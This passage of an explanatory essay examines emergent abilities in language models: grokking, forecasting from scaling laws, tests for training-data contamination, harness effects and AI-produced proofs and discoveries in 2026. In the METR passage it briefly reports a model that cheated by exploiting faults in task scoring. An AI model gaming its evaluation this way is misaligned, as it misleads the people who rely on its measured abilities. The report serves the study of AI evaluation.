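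Suppose that 30% of the networks at one size score 95% and the rest score 5%, and that at the next size 60% score 95%. The average rises from 32% to 59%, although no network scores near either average, and the most common score goes from 5% to 95%. The chance of a high score has doubled, but a researcher who trains only one network at each size could see a jump, two high scores or two low ones, depending on the random seeds.

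The two groups remained under a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. There was also a real minimum size, below which no network succeeded. But the first successes appeared at sizes well below those at which most networks succeeded, so a curve based on a single run at each size would place the threshold too high.

In another experiment, Zhao, Qin and colleagues reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to new random weights, then retrained it on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, one group of models scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Since guessing gives 25%, the lower group had mainly failed to answer in the required form, so much of the split reflects format rather than knowledge. Resetting the final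 layers of a small trained model also only roughly approximates training large models from scratch many times, which would be far too expensive.

The researchers' grammar test shows the effect of the seed more clearly. To turn "The dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front. A network might instead learn to move the first auxiliary, "can", a rule that also works for simple sentences. The training questions fitted both rules, and only other sentences in the data favoured one over the other. Some six-layer networks learned the English rule and got every test question right, while others trained on the same data learned the wrong rule and got them all wrong.

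### Steady progress behind a sudden change

Jumps can also occur while a single network trains. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. It answered almost all of these correctly within 1,000 steps, but did hardly better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000. By about step 1,000,000 it got nearly all of that half right too. The researchers called this late and sudden generalisation "grokking".

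Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a similar network added numbers modulo 113. It represented each number as a rotation, combined the two rotations, and read the sum from the result, as when adding hours on a clock face. It did this at several frequencies, so some rotations went round the circle more times than others as the numbers rose from 0 to 112.

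Knowing the method, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at earlier stages of training. They removed every frequency except the important ones and calculated the "restricted loss", which shows how well the rotation method works by itself. Then they removed only the important frequencies and calculated the "excluded loss", which shows how well the network does without the method. Both measures changed steadily while the test score was still flat. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that memorised answers at first interfered with the general method on new sums. The score jumped during a final "cleanup", when this interference faded.

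Parity functions give an even simpler example. Suppose a network is trained on strings of 50 bits, each labeled by whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd. Knowing only one or two of the positions doesn't help, because the remaining bits change the answer half the time. Suppose also that training raises the weight of each secret position steadily from 0 to 1, and that the network's score depends on the product of the three weights. The product is 0.008 when each weight is 0.2, 0.125 when each is 0.5, and 0.51 when each is 0.8. The score therefore hardly rises in the first half of training, even though the weights grow at a constant rate.

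Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, analyse how real networks learn such functions. They prove that the secret positions can be recovered from Fourier gaps, which are differences between how training acts on those positions and on the others. Such measures can reveal progress before it appears in the score.

How suddenly grokking happens depends heavily on the set-up. Power and colleagues found that training and test scores rose closer together in time when there was more training data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Grokking also isn't limited to neural networks, as Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*.

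These experiments follow one small network through training, whereas claims about emergent abilities compare models of different sizes. There is less evidence for language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation. Such changes are hard to attribute to a single metric, but word length and vocabulary do not show what changed inside the network.

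### How well can anyone forecast a jump?

Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here e is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to smaller models. Forecasting a test score is harder, and a continuous metric does not always solve the problem.

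In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the way multiple-choice tests are scored is one reason abilities are hard to predict. On a set of science questions, the correlation between training compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered that share further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

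The wrong options cause this loss of predictability. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2%, but raises the probability of the only wrong option from 0.5% to 3%. The correct answer's share of their combined probability falls from 67% to 40%, so the model now chooses the wrong option even though it predicts the correct text better than before. A forecaster therefore has to predict the wrong answers' probabilities too.

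Recent results are mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which accuracy often followed simple formulas in controlled experiments, and describes methods for identifying the more predictable tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) claims to accurately predict the performance of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 from training compute and the amount of context in the prompt. But a good fit to two models of similar size is weak evidence about an ability that might appear only in a much larger model.

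*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) agrees with Du and colleagues that models trained on the same text to the same loss have similar abilities. It adds that the relation between loss and ability is "not always predictable or even monotonic", so a model's score on some task may fall as its loss improves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still calls reliable forecasting of test scores a challenge.

Sudden rises remain the hardest to forecast. If every model so far scores at chance, the data are consistent with a threshold just ahead, one far ahead, or none at all. Progress measures could help in principle, but researchers usually derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Fine-tuning may give some warning. Zhao, Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models trained directly on an emergent task showed the ability at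 smaller sizes, perhaps because examples of the task were scarce in ordinary training text.

### Is a surprise the same as emergence?

According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, most researchers in the field use Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think this definition misses what "emergent" means in other sciences. In their sense, a property of a system is emergent only if it allows a new, shorter description that predicts the system's behaviour without the underlying details. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden or surprising.

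They also distinguish two ways that complex behaviour can arise. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts produce it by interacting in simple ways, as when atoms form a crystal. The gliders of a cellular automaton seem to be another example. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes structure from a complex environment, as brains and language models do. If training adds that structure piece by piece, the training may be enough to explain a new ability. Similarly, a program that needs every line to work improves abruptly when someone adds the last one, but few people would call that emergence.

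Others use "emergence" in a sense closer to the original. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, treats jumps in language models' abilities as phase transitions, like water freezing. Krakauer and colleagues object that temperature is a single quantity, while a language model's "scale" combines billions of parameters with a vast, structured body of text. It is also unclear whether a jump in a score reflects any reorganisation inside the model. A third view, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), is that supposedly emergent abilities come from combining memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

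The modular-addition network appears to meet Krakauer and colleagues' standard, because a few rotations explain its answers, with no need to list its weights. Krakauer and colleagues are more cautious about OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal activity represented the state of the board, but others described what it had learned as a large collection of rules of thumb. For most abilities of large language models, nobody knows enough about the mechanism to apply the standard. The standard gives a better account of emergence than surprise does, but a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be able to do something dangerous still has to worry about surprising abilities, whether or not they count as emergent.

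### Surprise and the training signal

A sudden gain in ability need not exceed the information in the training signal. In the parity example, there are 19,600 possible sets of three positions, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 30 examples, the right set is almost certainly the only one left. An observer with unlimited computing power could then identify it, but a network might need many more training steps before its score improved, because finding the rule takes computation even when the labels contain all the information needed.

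For modular division, the training equations do not determine the missing half of the table, so the network had to rely on its tendency to learn some kinds of rule over others. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, more than halved the data needed on a related task. Their networks never generalised on one more complicated formula, even when trained on 95% of the table. In each case the result depended on how well the network's tendencies suited the rule, which is a separate matter from how abruptly the score rose.

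A predictable gain may still exceed the training signal in one of the usual senses. Simple probability explains why a chess model that imitates many weak players can beat all of them when sampled at a low temperature, and theory predicts that larger models will combine more skills than their training texts illustrate. The shape of a performance curve also does not show where an ability came from. GPT-3's addition scores could have risen in the same way whether it worked out the sums or remembered them from web pages.

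## How can one show that an ability was not already in the data?

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether GPT-3 could have memorised the answers to three-digit addition problems. They searched its training text for 2,000 problems from their test, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17, they would account for less than one percentage point of its 80% score.

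This makes it unlikely that GPT-3 recalled most of its answers from its training data. But a search finds only the wordings that the searchers thought to look for, and this one would have missed a table of sums. Word problems are even harder to find, because the names and numbers can all change while the solution method stays the same. Outsiders usually cannot search at all, since few developers publish their training data, so they test the model instead. When a Qwen model completed MATH500 problems word for word, it was clear that the problems had been in its training data. A failure to complete them would have shown much less, because a model can learn from a text it cannot reproduce.

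### New problems and new rules

Writing new test problems avoids the need to search the training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI hired people to write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 school mathematics problems that matches the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a widely used older set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the most advanced models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised some of those problems.

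The comparison can detect only fairly large effects. For a model that gets about 80% right on two sets of this size, chance produces a typical difference of 1.6 percentage points. A drop of 8 points is too large to be luck, but a drop of 2 could be luck or slightly harder problems. GSM1k also tests only whether a model has memorised particular problems. A model that has seen a thousand problems about shared sweets may solve a new one by following the usual pattern.

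To test for this, researchers also change the rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested models on 11 familiar tasks with an altered assumption, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, or addition in base nine, where 35 + 26 is 62 instead of the familiar 61. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than they could have by reciting, but much worse than under the usual rules. The drop is hard to interpret, because people who grew up with base ten can add but would also make more mistakes in base nine. Success under altered rules is more informative than failure, and newer models succeed much more often. For instance, reinforcement learning taught some models to solve the algebra problems in invented notation.

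### Problems that did not exist yet

A model cannot have memorised a problem written after its training ended. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard for GPT-4, the chance that all ten successes would fall in the older group would be 1 in 184,756. The new problems may have been somewhat harder, but probably not by enough to explain the result.

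The method depends on knowing when training ended, but developers often continue to train a model after the cutoff date they publish for its pre-training data. A new problem may also be a reworded version of an old one, since people who write contest problems read earlier contests.

Researchers avoid both difficulties if they write all the training data themselves. In the invented world of Abreu and colleagues, the model could not have recalled its answers to the two-step questions. Researchers can be similarly certain about networks that learn division modulo 97. No other design rules out so much, but the networks are small and their worlds are simple, so the results show what training can do in principle, not what a particular large model has done.

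### Models that stop at a given year

Some researchers have tried to get the same control at a larger scale by training models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. No book or newspaper of that time contains a computer program, so they gave a series of such models a few short Python programs as examples and asked them to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked.

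The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they slowly improved with scale. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that copied the example and made small random changes could also have produced the decoder in 100 attempts.

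A more ambitious test is whether such a model can make a discovery that people made only after its training text ends. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers as examples. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They do not report running any of these tests.

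The main difficulty is keeping later text out. A library may misdate a book, or a reprint may have a modern introduction. A smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version shows some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern software for reading scanned pages is accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. A single footnote with Einstein's equations could ruin a test of general relativity, whereas a few leaked facts about Roosevelt hardly matter for a test of Python.

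Researchers therefore also need to test the cutoff itself. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how many bits each model needed to encode descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For several models of historical text, the number began to rise around the cutoff date and stayed higher afterwards. The researchers also asked the models questions about the events, since a correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage.

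Even a rise in prediction error at the right time does not prove a clean cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a nominal cutoff of 1840, tested on histories that scholars compiled later. The model's error rose gradually, starting before 1840, because many of the court chronicles in its training data stop at 1820. Other models of old Chinese text showed a similar rise, including one whose training data contained one of the test histories.

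Information about the future can also enter through the tokenizer, the list of words and word pieces that a model reads and writes. Developers build this list from the most common strings in a body of text, so a list built in 2025 might have a token for a disease that nobody had named in 2015. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models of scientific text with one for each year from 2013 to 2025, therefore has a separate tokenizer for each year. A researcher could use such a series to test a discovery by looking for the first year in which a model gets the answer. However, these models only fill in missing words and cannot write out an argument.

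### Separating the model from its software

Even if nothing has leaked, a high score may not be due to the model alone. A language model usually works inside a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what stays in its working memory. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player must discover. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory.

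The model was the same in both cases, so the difference of 37 points came from the software. The higher score could still reflect the model's own ability if the added software only kept it from losing track of earlier moves, because the model still had to work out the rules of the games without hints. If the harness did contain hints about the games, they could account for part of the score. ARC Prize compares models using the standard harness, since otherwise a better score might reflect better software.

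Holding the harness fixed is not always enough, because a model may suit one harness better than another. Suppose an old model scores 20% in an old harness and 45% in a new one, while a new model scores 40% in the old harness and 85% in the new one. Starting from the old model in the old harness, changing only the harness adds 25 points and changing only the model adds 20, but changing both adds 65. The extra 20 points come from the combination and cannot be attributed to either change alone.

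How researchers count successes can matter even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. An attempt that gets the right result by exploiting a fault in the scoring shows some ability, but not the one the task was meant to measure.

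The prompt and the number of attempts need the same care. A prompt to work out what follows if all observers measure the same speed of light already contains one of the two postulates of special relativity. As with pass@k, a model may seem to gain an ability when it has only been given more attempts. The choice of question can matter too. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays reports that two older models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the results in ordinary chats. Part of the difference between the models may have been that someone had asked Astra first. Knowing that a problem can be solved also helps, because people then know where to direct their effort.

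### Problems that nobody had solved

Testing a model on an open problem avoids many of these doubts about memorisation, because if no one has solved the problem, no training text contains the solution. This is the strongest test available for a large model whose training data are secret.

One weakness of announcements of solved problems is that developers choose what to announce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* says of Astra's ten results that "the missing number is the denominator". OpenAI acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success, but did not give the number of failures, their cost or the amount of human guidance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an existence proof. They show that a model can solve a hard open problem, but not how often.

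In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed the list in advance. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, picked 68 that he thought were especially difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

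A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
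| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted in the original test. Astra solved the first two every time, which suggests that its score depended little on luck and largely on the budget. On most of the other problems, it made two to five attempts without solving any. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the fixed test.

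The requirement to write the proof in Lean probably lowered the score. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its argument took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, largely because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the argument used. A model could have found a correct proof and run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

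Open problems can also be solved, and later models may then train on the solutions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in that release. A fair comparison with later models would therefore have to use the other 51.

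### What a formal proof certifies

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. People can therefore check the result without trusting the model or reading the argument, as long as they trust whoever translated the problem into Lean and the small program at the centre of Lean that checks the steps.

Translating a problem into Lean can introduce errors that are easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that n − 5 + 5 = n for every natural number n is therefore false in Lean, where n = 3 gives 5, although it is true in ordinary arithmetic, which allows negative numbers. If someone translated an open problem carelessly, a model could disprove the Lean version without solving the real problem. For the Erdős benchmark, a separate program also confirms that the model has proved the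 original statement without changing it or adding axioms.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem statement allows. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), few mathematicians think the 166-page proof is wrong, because its Lean version compiled, but mathematicians found it so badly written that they had learned little from it.

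On 20 November two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, claimed a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reported soon afterwards that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

On the same day, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it the next day and found every step valid. Hindustan Times added that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement at the top of the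 file is the Riemann hypothesis. That check covers much less text than the proof, but software cannot do it alone.

People did carry out this step for a third problem on the Clay list, the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in October that a model had solved half of it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page explanation.

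One also cannot tell from a Lean proof who or what found it. Alpöge says he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, but the code would look the same if he had done all of the work or none of it.

### Tracing what went in

Training text cannot contain the solution to an open problem, but it can contain most of one. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on related fluid equations for about a year before OpenAI's announcement, and had used OpenAI's products in that work. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company considers it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

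OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, which is good evidence against copying. A hint would be harder to detect. Knowing whether to try to prove that flows always stay smooth or to look for one that breaks down takes only one bit of information, but it might save months. OpenAI did not need this particular hint, because it had different groups of agents try each direction. But it says a rumour that two of the Clay problems had been solved prompted it to start.

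The company's staff also steered the search. After about 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI system to pass the best ideas between groups. Eventually about 10,000 agents worked together, with access to a stored copy of the internet, and found the proof after 88 hours. The result is therefore evidence of what the model, the harness, a lot of computation and a team of researchers can do together, and weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

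A dispute in biology the same month was harder to settle. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said that the company's agents had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed short repeated stretches of DNA next to two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

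Within days, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched its work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports this claim and the company's denial. The group says it had studied the system for four years.

Both sides could be telling the truth. The repeats are in the DNA database, so anyone who looks in the right place can find them, and a Stanford team independently described a comparable system. The Copenhagen group's conversations would matter only if they had entered Claude's training data and made the agents more likely to notice that pattern among 200,000 genes. Picking one gene out of 200,000 takes less than 18 bits, so a passing remark would have been enough. Nobody outside the company can check its training data for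 such a remark, and finding one would still not show that it had made a difference. Notebookcheck points out that users also cannot audit the setting that is supposed to keep their chats out of training.

One could repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the conversations began. If that version found the repeats as often, the conversations probably made no difference. If it found them less often, the reason might be that it had not been trained on the conversations, or that it was a weaker model.

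### New to whom?

The enzyme system also shows that "new" has several meanings. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, in The Indian Express, reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and an unknown protein beside it. If the Copenhagen group is right, the repeats were new to the published literature but already known to some scientists. Whether they were new to Claude depends on its training data.

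A result can also be new to the model but already in the literature, like almost every sum that GPT-3 got right. Known results are easy to mistake for new ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that Bloom's catalogue had missed.

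Sceptics concentrate on whether an AI system's methods are new, which is a separate question from whether its results are. They argue that AI systems recombine techniques that people invented, so even a new theorem only rearranges what was in the data. The Yang–Mills proof fits this description well. It builds on methods that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s, which implies that it needed more labour rather than a new idea.

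People usually reply that most human mathematics also recombines known techniques. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had connected before. Such a connection is a recombination, and Tao counts it as an achievement. Finding the right combination can also be difficult, because a proof may need dozens of techniques in the right order.

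Some AI results seem to have contributed a connection of this kind. Quanta Magazine describes a solution from earlier in 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within a few days, related techniques had solved other important problems. This reuse is better evidence of a new method than the theorem's difficulty, because other mathematicians can learn a method and use it elsewhere. By the same standard, it is too early to judge the long proofs that nobody has yet understood.

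The reply does not fully answer the sceptics, because people also invented the techniques that the models combine. No result so far clearly shows an AI system inventing techniques on that scale, although an unread proof of 17 million lines might contain an example. The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem would be a better test. It asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, and Witten believes there is no earlier work like Balaban's for a model to build on.
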